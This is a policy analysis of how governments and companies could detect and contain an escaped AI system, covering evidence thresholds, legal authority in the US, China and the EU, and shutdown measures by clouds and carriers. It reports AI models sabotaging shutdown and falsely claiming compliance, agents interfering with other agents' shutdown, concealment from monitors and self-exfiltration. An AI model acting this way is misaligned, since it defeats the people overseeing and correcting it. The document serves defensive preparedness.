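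But the degrees cannot serve as the trigger, because they describe how an incident turned out. Stix and colleagues intended to measure severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) separately from persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but used the same dollar estimate for both. An incident that has cost almost nothing but is very hard to stop therefore looks the same on their graph as one that an engineer could end in a minute, and the main purpose of an early trigger is to distinguish the two. They recognize the difficulty, calling loss of control a "creeping problem" in which the moment of losing control may be hard to identify, and noting that a contained Deviation may be an early warning of something worse. Replication, from the RAND list, helps because it is evidence of persistence that appears before the damage does.

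### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Gruetzemacher grades incidents by the response they warrant. Class 0 covers measures confined to a single data center. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, and Class 2 measures shut it down on a wide scale. Each class has one set of measures for adversarial loss of control and another for accidents.

| Class | Escalatory measures (adversarial) | Circuit breakers (accidental) | Evidence needed |
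|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve | No standard stated |
| 1 | Segmenting or shutting down networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation | For an adversarial system, confirmation that it depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | "Extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level |

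The evidence column contains little because Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. He says the response should still work when both are poor. That is plausible for a circuit breaker that engineers can reset within minutes, but much harder to accept for a power cut that he expects would affect the medical care, food and water of billions of people. He also generally rules out automatic triggers for Class 2 because of the risk of false positives.

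He also doubts that anyone could get such strong verification quickly, so he suggests keeping Class 2 as a last resort. He adds that there may need to be protocols for shutting down the infrastructure by default if the people in charge of it can't be reached. Drafters should be wary of this suggestion because it would make losing contact with officials a trigger, and a storm or a saboteur could cause that without any rogue AI.

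A second problem is that the right column of the table depends on knowing whether the incident is adversarial or accidental. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell the two apart at the start of an incident. Gomez and colleagues considered using intent as a criterion but dropped it because responders can rarely establish it when they first assess an incident. The WHO's rules also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

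A playbook could get around this by using a circuit breaker first in both cases and observing the result. If the incident was an accident, it should stop when the connection breaks. Copies that reappear on new accounts an hour later are evidence of an adversary. A dormant system would look like an accident that had ended, but the test takes little effort and gives officials evidence they would otherwise lack.

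Officials cannot yet use the classes to decide when to act, since an incident belongs to Class 1 if it merits Class 1 measures. To avoid this circularity, Gruetzemacher proposes that the damage needed to justify a class of measures be roughly as large as the damage those measures would cause. His rule does not account for the chance that the threat is not real.

### How sure officials need to be

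Probability can be added with simple arithmetic. Suppose a measure costs C whether or not the threat is real, and that acting now avoids a loss of B if it is. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Officials who act pay C. Officials who do nothing face an expected loss of p × B. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p × B > C, which is the same as p > C / B.

C / B is the evidence threshold. When officials are certain, p equals 1 and the rule reduces to Gruetzemacher's comparison, in which the threat must do more harm than the response. When they are only half sure, the threat must do twice as much harm. Even under certainty, the rules differ because Gruetzemacher would let a class of measures begin once the damage to society has passed a threshold, whereas B counts only damage that officials can still prevent. If officials wait for losses to accumulate, they can prevent less damage.

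The next table uses invented figures to show how the rule works. Segmentation means splitting a country's networks into parts that cannot reach one another.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Loss avoided if the threat is real (B) | Threshold (C / B) | Expected loss avoided at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one cloud region | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 1% | $2 billion |
| National segmentation | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% | $20 billion |
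| Cutting connections in several countries | $500 billion | $1,000 billion | 50% | $200 billion |

At 20% suspicion, isolating the cloud region is clearly justified, since it costs $0.1 billion and avoids an expected $2 billion in losses. National segmentation is also justified, costing $10 billion to avoid an expected $20 billion. The multi-country cut is not, because it would cost $500 billion to avoid an expected $200 billion. A playbook therefore needs a separate trigger for each measure, because evidence strong enough for one can be too weak for another.

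If officials take the measures one after another, they should count only the additional losses each one prevents. Suppose segmentation would prevent everything that isolating the region prevents. Once the region is isolated, segmentation saves a further $90 billion instead of $100 billion, so its threshold rises to about 11%. By the same reasoning, the threshold for the multi-country cut rises to about 56%. The decisions at 20% stay the same, but with less room for error.

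A measure may also fail. If it works with probability e, it avoids an expected loss of e × B, and the threshold becomes C / (e × B). With an even chance of success, the threshold for national segmentation doubles to 20%, so a 20% suspicion no longer exceeds it. If the multi-country cut has only a 40% chance of working, no amount of evidence could justify it, because it costs $500 billion and avoids an expected loss of only $400 billion even when officials are certain the threat is real.

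This matters greatly for Class 1 measures, which, Gruetzemacher warns, depend on the AI system needing infrastructure the authorities can control. A capable AI might have moved to household devices, in which case e could be very small. Officials who can prove that a rogue AI exists may still lack grounds for cutting a network, because they also need evidence that the cut would stop it.

### When to wait for better evidence

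Passing the threshold does not always mean officials should act immediately. Further checks might clear up the doubt and prevent a needless measure, though the threat can do damage in the meantime.

Suppose a check would settle the question completely, and a real threat would do damage D while officials waited. Acting at once is worth p × B − C. Waiting is worth p × (B − D − C), because officials then pay for the measure only if the threat is real. Waiting is better when

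(1 − p) × C > p × D.

The left side is the expected cost of acting needlessly, and the right side is the expected damage from the delay. At 20% suspicion, the expected cost of needless national segmentation is 80% of $10 billion, or $8 billion. Waiting is worthwhile if a real threat would do less than $40 billion of damage during the check, even though 20% is twice the threshold. For the cloud region, the break-even figure is only $0.4 billion, so there is seldom a reason to wait. Real checks are imperfect, so waiting is somewhat less attractive than these figures suggest.

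Together, the two results favor isolating the region at once and checking the evidence before segmenting the country. Isolation may also slow the spread, which reduces D and leaves more time for the check.

The time available depends on the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. Any measure can save much less once the system has spread, so a few hours' delay during this window could lose most of B. Some accidental losses of control, by contrast, develop over years as institutions come to depend on AI. There is time to study these, and an emergency trigger would be the wrong tool for them.

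### Where the formula is weak

The most obvious weakness is that nobody knows p, because there is no long record of how often such alarms are false. Officials can still make some decisions with a range. Suppose experts agree only that p lies between 5% and 40%. With the invented figures, isolating the cloud region is justified across that whole range, while the multi-country cut is not justified at any point in it. The disagreement matters only for national segmentation, so officials should focus on gathering evidence for that decision.

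A low probability can be enough to justify preparing but not acting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority. Their figure refers to the overall risk, not the probability that a particular alarm is real. An official who used 5% as a trigger would be justified in isolating the region but not in segmenting the country.

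Extreme losses cause more trouble because they make the threshold very low. Stix and colleagues set the top of their scale at $550 trillion but noted that they had found no accepted figure for an existential catastrophe. If B is $550 trillion, the threshold for the $500 billion cut is about 0.09%, or roughly one chance in 1,100. Almost any alarm would meet that threshold, so anyone who wanted a shutdown could justify one just by claiming a risk of extinction.

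The probability p must be the probability of the loss being counted, and a 20% chance that a rogue AI is present is not a 20% chance of extinction. Suppose that one rogue AI in a thousand would cause a $550 trillion catastrophe if nobody cut the connections, and that the others would cost $1 trillion as before. The expected loss at 20% rises from $200 billion to about $310 billion, still below the $500 billion cost of the cut. At three in a thousand, the expected loss is about $530 billion and the cut is justified. Nobody can tell one in a thousand from three in a thousand for an event that has never happened, so this calculation cannot determine whether the cut is justified.

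Drafters could respond by counting catastrophic losses only when there is evidence that the system could cause them, such as access to weapons or power grids. This would be a political choice. People who think extinction is a realistic outcome will consider it reckless, since the first clear evidence might come too late. Others will point out that C can also be extreme. A long blackout kills people, and the formula has to convert their deaths into dollars to make any comparison. Gomez and colleagues raise a similar concern about severity scales, which give more weight to harms that are easy to count, such as property damage, than to harms that are diffuse or fall on marginalized groups.

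The last weakness is that somebody may have falsified the evidence. The formula assumes that an adversary can't influence p, but a rogue AI might hide its traces to keep the estimate low. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Some models in those experiments claimed to have complied while describing what they had done to prevent the shutdown. The suspect model's own explanations are therefore poor evidence, and so are any logs it could have edited.

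Faked evidence of a rogue AI may be the greater danger. A hostile state or a criminal could copy a stolen model onto rented servers in three countries and wait for governments to react. With the invented figures, anyone who can fake a 10% suspicion can get a government to do $10 billion of damage to its own economy. Publishing the trigger would show attackers what to fake, but keeping it secret would prevent the public from checking whether officials had followed it.

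The best protection against tampering is evidence from sources that a single intruder is unlikely to control. Three reports that all rely on the same laboratory's logs count as one source. The laboratory can compare files, the cloud provider can check billing records and power use, and a carrier can see traffic between the machines. Investigators may also find evidence outside technical records. Gomez and colleagues point out that intelligence services, journalists and media auditors uncovered a cluster of Russian influence operations that AI companies' own data would not have revealed.

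A duty officer should not have to estimate a probability during an incident. Drafters can do that beforehand and list the observations they think correspond to each threshold. In the Irish case, one provider's report of unfamiliar model copies on accounts using a stolen card might be enough to isolate a cloud region. National segmentation might require the laboratory to confirm the match and another provider to find copies that reappeared after the accounts were closed. Before a multi-country cut, the playbook could require a government institute to repeat the match on a machine image it had taken itself, along with evidence that the smaller measures had failed and that the larger one would work. Each added confirmation makes forgery harder but takes more time, so drafters would have to check that collecting the evidence would not delay each measure too long.

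## Choosing who may give the order

Once evidence crosses a threshold, someone with authority still has to give an order, and that person usually can't carry it out alone. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of an emergency switch, and notes that this may not be the company that developed the AI system. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

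### Six candidates

The developer could act fastest. It can stop its own service without anyone's permission, and it knows the model better than any official does. But it controls only its own machines, and it has reasons to wait, because it would lose sales in a shutdown and trust if it admitted to an escape.

A national regulator can compel other companies too, if a statute covers them, and it has to justify its orders in court. Its weakness is that it often learns of an incident from the company responsible. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the deadlines for such reports. California allows 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, and New York's new law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible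 disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A regulator that relied on these reports could learn of an escape after the best time to contain it had passed.

A head of government can direct several ministries at once and answers to voters, but relies on advisers for information and may have strong views about rogue AI. President Trump wrote on 14 September 2026 that the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world is a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If he were the only person who could sign an order, officials would first have to persuade him that such an emergency was possible. A leader convinced that AI will take over might sign too readily.

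A panel of national AI safety institutes would be better at judging the evidence, since its members regularly test advanced models. It would be slow unless the institutes kept staff on call, and it would have no power over companies. It would also be only weakly accountable, because each member would answer to a different government.

The UN-anchored coordinator that Truby proposes would have the widest membership but could probably do little more than warn states and convene them. The UN Security Council can bind states, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto there. Washington or Beijing could therefore block any order that affected its own AI companies.

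An automatic rule needs no decision during the emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues point to refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Engineers there know which pressures and temperatures are dangerous and can measure them, but nobody has an instrument that measures loss of control over an AI. An automatic rule would have to rely on an indirect sign, such as the same unlicensed model file appearing on many machines, and a software company's botched update would trigger it too.

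The table compares the candidates. The speeds are rough estimates, since no government has run such a procedure.

| Candidate | Speed | Information | Accountability | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes to hours | Best on its own model, poor on copies elsewhere | Owners, customers, courts | Its own services, wherever they run |
| National regulator | Hours to days | Company reports and inspections | Courts and legislature | Foreign companies that do business in its territory |
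| Head of government | Hours, if reachable | Briefings | Voters, legislature, courts | Requests to other governments |
| Panel of safety institutes | Days, or hours with staff on call | Strong on models, weak on networks | Spread over several governments | Members' territory, if their governments act on its findings |
| UN-anchored coordinator | Days | Whatever states share | Member states | Almost every state for warnings, none for orders |
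| Automatic rule | Seconds | Only what its sensors measure | Whoever wrote and approved it | Wherever operators have installed it |

No candidate does well on every criterion, so a playbook would do better to divide the work. The institutes could check the evidence without having to command anyone, and a regulator could give most orders. Heads of government are too hard to reach to approve every account closure, but only they have the standing to order measures that would disrupt a whole country.

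### What American law allows

The United States has no law written for a rogue AI, but in June 2026 its government showed that it could use an older power to get a model taken offline. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models. Two weeks later, officials let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

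The case shows that an official can get a developer to act within a day. The same approach would not have worked on an escaped model, because export controls restrict what a company may supply and to whom, and no company is supplying a copy that runs on stolen servers.

Several members of Congress want a power designed for the purpose. The most detailed text is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. In the draft of 13 July, the secretary of homeland security gives the order, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which can mean any of four things:

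- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires harm, so the secretary could act much earlier than existing laws on incident reporting would suggest. The fourth is so broad that an ordinary malfunction might qualify. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would carry out the order, which could range from suspending one account to shutting a system down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials would not get direct access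 to its servers.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is severe for a company earning $500 million a year, the minimum for the bill to apply, but a company earning $50 billion a year could pay the fine for almost seven years with one year's revenue. The government could also ask a federal court to intervene.

As a basis for a playbook, the bill has two large gaps. The first is that orders would go to companies that sell access to very expensive models, so the bill would not cover a carrier, or a cloud provider that had unknowingly rented machines to an escaped copy. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the current text also would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lieu called them "a difficult problem".

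The other gap is that the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers might reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. They would still have to show that an unreleased model counts as technology the company sells.

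On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would instead require developers to build a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. His AI Emergency Button Act, apparently S.5417, stalled on 16 September when he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that an open-ended requirement could extend to search engines and medical software, as News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey introduced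 a House bill of the same name, according to Targeted News Service. Kennedy's design avoids giving the government a new power, but it would let a reluctant developer delay using the switch.

The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act before an incident, based on a prediction. If Congress passed both this bill and Lieu's, two secretaries could order the same company to stop on different grounds, and a playbook would have to specify which one a foreign government should call. California is considering its own halt power.

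In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", making him another possible decision-maker (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The appointment alone doesn't let Clayton order a company to shut down a model, since that authority would have to come from a statute or an existing presidential power. Under Lieu's bill, he would be one of the two officials the secretary must consult.

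### China's four phases and the European Commission's powers

China is extending its general emergency system to AI. Its Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for them, responding, and rebuilding. In February 2025 the government's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies prepare, watch for trouble, respond quickly and review what they did.

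Zhang and colleagues caution that China's AI rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. The guidelines also address the companies that provide AI services, but a playbook must specify which official can overrule those companies. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gives part of the answer. It allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area if the State Council, China's cabinet, decides on or approves them. Few officials can therefore authorize this disruptive measure.

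The Emergency Response Law also makes each county government responsible for emergencies in its own area. If an emergency spreads to another county, the next government above both takes charge. An international playbook can't copy this rule, because no authority stands above Ireland, Canada, Brazil and Japan.

The European Union comes closest to having such an authority. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based, if they offer their models in the EU. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent scientific panel can alert the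 Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU.

The EU's 27 member states have agreed in advance to let the European Commission give companies instructions that apply in all of them. But they designed the procedure for supervising products. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Its orders also go to the provider. A recall would remove a model from shops and websites but would not affect a copy that nobody had put on the market.

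### Orders that come before proof

An escaped model can spread while officials verify that it exists, so a playbook would sometimes let them order containment before they finish verifying. People harmed by such an order could reasonably ask what gave officials the right to issue it. One reply is that legislatures consented in advance, when they debated and approved the playbook before anyone knew whom it would affect. They also limited it to certain narrow acts, and a court or parliament can examine each order afterward and refuse to ratify it.

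Consent can cover harms that nobody foresaw, though a critic may deny this. A patient can validly consent to an operation with unpredictable complications because they know what the surgeon will do and roughly how badly it could go. By the same test, a parliament can consent to a rule that freezes for 72 hours any account running a matching file, even though it can't foresee that one of them belongs to a hospital's supplier. It can't meaningfully consent to "all necessary measures", because nobody could tell it what those would be or how much damage they might do.

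The critic's point gets stronger as time passes. A parliament that approves a playbook in 2027 knows little about the models of 2035, or about how many hospitals and banks will depend on them. It would need to renew its consent as the possible damage grew.

The June order shows how hard it is to keep a power narrow. Export controls usually restrict physical goods such as advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* noted, but officials used them to decide who could use software over the internet. By Anthropic's account, the order did not explain the security concern in detail, and the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in giving this account, and the commerce secretary later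 said the two sides had worked closely together in the following weeks to analyze and approve the model. Even so, few of the legislators who approved export controls probably expected them to take a chatbot offline. A playbook should therefore list the acts it permits, because a statement of purpose leaves officials too much discretion.

Ratification after the event is a limited safeguard because it can't undo the harm, and politicians may be reluctant to say that their own government caused a blackout unnecessarily. It is only worth having if refusing to ratify has consequences, such as ending the measure immediately and compensating those it hurt.

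Under Lieu's bill, the only person reviewing an order for about the first week might be the secretary who gave it. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and the petition fails if no answer comes. The company can take the case to a federal appeals court in Washington, which is a real but slower check. Only the company has these rights, though a hospital that relied on the model might lose more. The secretary must also report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. In July, The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raised the related political worry that the administration in office would decide when to use the power.

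People in countries outside the agreement have a different complaint, which is that their parliaments never approved it. The June order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, so people lost access because of a decision by a government they could not vote out. Applied strictly, this objection would rule out most government action, since a state that closes its airports also strands foreigners without asking them. Freezing accounts in a state's own data centers is similar. The objection is much stronger when a measure cuts off another country's hospitals, or when officials break into servers there to delete a copy of the AI.

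International law has a narrow substitute for consent in such cases. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, as a cut that shut down a neighbor's hospitals probably would. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger. This might exclude a government whose own laboratory had let the model escape, even though that government could well have the best information and the strongest reason to act.

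Supporters of early action can fairly reply that outsiders did not consent to the AI's escape either, and that waiting also exposes them to harm. But this reply lets the acting state decide what is good for people it does not represent, and the state could be wrong. The reply would be more convincing if outsiders could join the playbook on equal terms and those who had not joined could claim compensation.

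Advance consent can justify minor, reversible measures on a state's own territory, even before the emergency is verified. It does not justify cutting off countries that never signed. To do that, the acting states would need either permission or a much stronger case that the emergency is real.

### Cheap measures low down, costly ones at the top

If the justification weakens as the damage grows, more damaging measures should require approval from a higher authority. A playbook should assign decisions by their effect rather than by the type of switch, because the same type of switch can have small or large effects. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a network operator can block a single address or sever many connections, and that someone who controls a data center can disconnect one chip or the entire site. The next table assigns decisions by effect for the three measures in the invented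 example, which cost $0.1 billion, $10 billion and $500 billion.

| Measure | Who orders it | Who confirms the evidence | If the person can't be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one cloud region | The provider's duty engineer or the regulator's duty officer | A second engineer | The provider acts, and the officer can reverse it |
| National segmentation | A minister | The regulator and the national safety institute | The decision passes down a list of deputies |
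| Cutting connections in several countries | The head of each government, for its own territory | Institutes from at least two countries | No order; smaller measures stay in place |

Drafters also have to choose how many people must agree. Suppose officials have a 90% chance of reaching any one person in time, and each person they reach will always approve a justified order but has a 10% chance of approving an unjustified one. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

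| Rule | Order given in a real emergency | Order given in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 90% | 9% |
| One person, with two deputies in turn | 99.9% | 10% |
| Any two of three people | 97.2% | 2.3% |
| All three people | 72.9% | 0.07% |

Naming deputies nearly removes the risk that no one answers, but it does little to prevent bad judgment because one person still decides. That arrangement suits measures that cause little disruption. For national segmentation, requiring two of three officials to agree reduces both risks compared with relying on one minister. Requiring all three would block more than a quarter of justified orders because at least one official could not be reached.

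The weak point is the assumption that the people on the list fail independently. Three people who read the same forged report may all make the same mistake, and an attack on the phone network could cut off all three at once. The people on the list should therefore work in different places, be reachable in more than one way and get their evidence from different sources.

A playbook should also state what happens when an official doesn't respond. Under Lieu's bill, an order stays in force if the secretary doesn't respond. For a measure with minor side effects, the equivalent rule would let a provider go ahead if the duty officer doesn't answer, since the officer can undo the measure an hour later. For a measure with major side effects, no answer should count as a refusal. An adversary could then delay a national cut by disrupting officials' communications, but under the opposite rule it could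 use the same disruption to cause one.

Deputies cannot make up for a government that doesn't respond. If three governments approve a cut and a fourth doesn't answer, the three can act only on their own territory.

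## Listing the actions for carriers, clouds and states

An order has to name an action that someone on duty can perform. "Contain the AI system" is too vague for an engineer to act on, but "stop the machines in these forty accounts and keep their disks" is specific enough. The engineer also needs legal permission, which may be lacking more often than the technical means. *The Law of Stop*, a September 2026 paper by Oren Perez, analyzed 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable stop. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. Few of the incidents can have involved an escaped model, so the proportions may not apply to a rogue AI. Even so, a playbook should list each action with the law that permits it.

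### A ladder of six actions

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, arranges the possible responses in an escalating sequence. Cutting off electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. The actions and actors in this table come from the paper. The other columns are rough estimates, since no government has tried the whole sequence.

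| Rung | Action | Who carries it out | How fast | How reversible | Who else is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | Continuous | Fully | Users who lose some privacy |
| 2 | Revoking credentials, voluntary network disconnection | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes | Within hours | Programs and customers that share the credentials |
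| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Minutes to hours | Within hours | Everyone who relies on the model |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | Hours, or days if a court must order it | Hours to days | Other customers in the building |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, data center operators | Minutes for each company, days to reach them all | Minutes to hours | Anyone who shares the addresses or links |
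| 6 | Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Days or longer under present US law | Hours to days | Neighbors on the same part of the grid |

Feldgoise and colleagues group kill switches by level of technology, from chips and buildings through communications networks to software. These levels and the rungs of the ladder are both poor guides to how much damage an action does. Switching off one rack in a data center hurts fewer people than suspending a cloud provider's operations across half a country, although the cloud provider is lower on the ladder. Each playbook entry therefore needs to name an action and limit its scale.

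The measures needed also depend on the type of incident. Feldgoise and colleagues note that if a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can filter the criminal's internet addresses or restrict access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the companies that control those measures.

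### What the developer can do

The developer can monitor more closely without permission and with little harm to others. It can keep logs for longer, assign staff to read them and compare an agent's reported activity with its network traffic. Colgan and colleagues warn that monitoring can fail because the system conceals what it is doing or because nobody is watching carefully enough. They see signs of concealment in tests of AI agents.

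The next step is to revoke credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that software presents to prove it may use a service). Once the developer revokes a key, the service refuses any program that presents it. Engineers can do this in minutes and issue a new key later, but until then any legitimate program that uses the same key also stops. This could be a nuisance for a company but a serious problem for a hospital.

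The developer can revoke only the credentials it knows about, and agents have already acquired credentials their operators did not know about. A playbook could require developers to keep an inventory of the access they give each agent. If the inventory turned out to be incomplete, they could revoke every credential issued in the affected system and replace them one by one. That would stop a lot of unrelated software, perhaps for a day, so it belongs further up the list than revoking a single key.

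Shutting down a model means the developer's servers stop answering requests to it. A developer can do this for one customer, for one version of the model or for everyone. The harm to customers depends on how easily they can switch to another supplier. A translator can open a different chatbot, but a company may need weeks to adapt software that depends on one model.

Companies and governments also need to know that the shutdown mechanism works. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that asks for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms and for independent, continuing verification that they work. An experiment published five days later supports the request for outside checks. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and two co-authors tested 17 AI models to see whether one agent would interfere with another's shutdown. Agents interfered in 38.3%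 of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

Financial Express rightly cautions that these laboratory tests do not show that today's systems would resist a real shutdown. The result does suggest an inexpensive precaution for a playbook, which is to have people or simple software carry out the shutdown and keep AI agents out of the chain of command.

### What clouds and data centers can do

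When a cloud provider suspends an account, it stops accepting the customer's logins and keys and pauses the customer's rented machines. The customer's stored files normally stay in place. An engineer can do this in minutes and reverse it nearly as quickly, although programs may lose unfinished work. The playbook should specify suspension and forbid deletion, because deletion destroys evidence and may be permanent.

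In the Irish example, fraudsters had opened the forty accounts with a stolen card, so suspending the accounts would hurt no legitimate customer. If the unauthorized copies are running inside a real company's account, however, suspending it would also stop the company's website and payroll. The provider can avoid some of this disruption by cutting individual machines off from the network while leaving them switched on. This also preserves what is in their memory, which investigators would lose if an engineer turned the machines off.

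A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a provider runs together. "Isolating a region" could mean three quite different things:

- The provider refuses to start new machines there. Existing customers keep running, but those who need more capacity cannot get it.
- The provider cuts traffic between the region and the outside. The machines keep running, but nobody outside can use the services on them.
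- The provider stops the machines. Recovery could take days, because many services depend on one another and engineers have to restart them in the right order.

The earlier example used an invented cost of $0.1 billion for isolating a region, but the real cost would vary enormously between these versions. A duty engineer could reasonably refuse new machines on thin evidence, while cutting all traffic needs better evidence and probably a regulator's approval.

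Advance permission would make the most difference to a cloud provider when it has to isolate a region. Contracts generally let a provider suspend a customer who commits fraud or endangers its systems. Most customers in the region would have done neither, and any of them might sue. The provider's lawyers would probably advise it to wait for an order. The playbook therefore needs a statute that protects companies when they follow a valid instruction, along with a way to compensate the customers.

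A dangerous model could run outside the big providers' clouds, on machines that a company owns or leases in a colocation data center, a building whose operator rents out space, electricity and network connections. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation center. The license restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

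Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments described as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't shut down the model, and nobody has a full list of the credentials to revoke.

The building's operator could still switch off one customer's machines or the whole site. Because it controls both the grid supply and its own generators, the machines would stop. Other customers would be unaffected if staff knew which machines to switch off. But an operator may be unwilling to act, impossible to reach or itself compromised, as Colgan and colleagues point out. A court order could overcome a refusal, but getting one takes time.

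A playbook could shorten this step considerably. The state could require each large data center to have a contact on duty at all hours, keep a current record of which customer uses which machines, and obey an authenticated order before contesting it in court. But officials would be unfamiliar with many of the sites. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

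### What a carrier does when it cuts a connection

Every machine on the internet uses a numerical address, and data travel in small packets marked with their destination's address. Carriers run routers, the devices that read the address and pass each packet on. To block an address, a carrier instructs its routers to discard packets going to or from it. The machine at that address keeps running, but nobody can reach it through that carrier.

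A carrier can block an IP address in minutes and unblock it just as fast. The main risk is to bystanders, because many customers can share an address and cloud providers reassign addresses. An address that a rogue copy used on Saturday might belong to a dental clinic by Tuesday. Officials should date every list of addresses and have the cloud providers recheck it daily.

Carriers can also stop exchanging routes, which affects many more people. The internet consists of separate networks that use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbors which blocks of addresses they can deliver to. When a carrier withdraws a route, it tells its neighbors that they can no longer reach a block of addresses through it. If no other network offers a path, the whole block becomes unreachable. Networks generally ignore announcements for blocks of fewer than 256 addresses, so a carrier can't use this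 method against a single machine. A carrier can also stop exchanging routes with a neighboring network entirely, which stops all direct traffic between the two.

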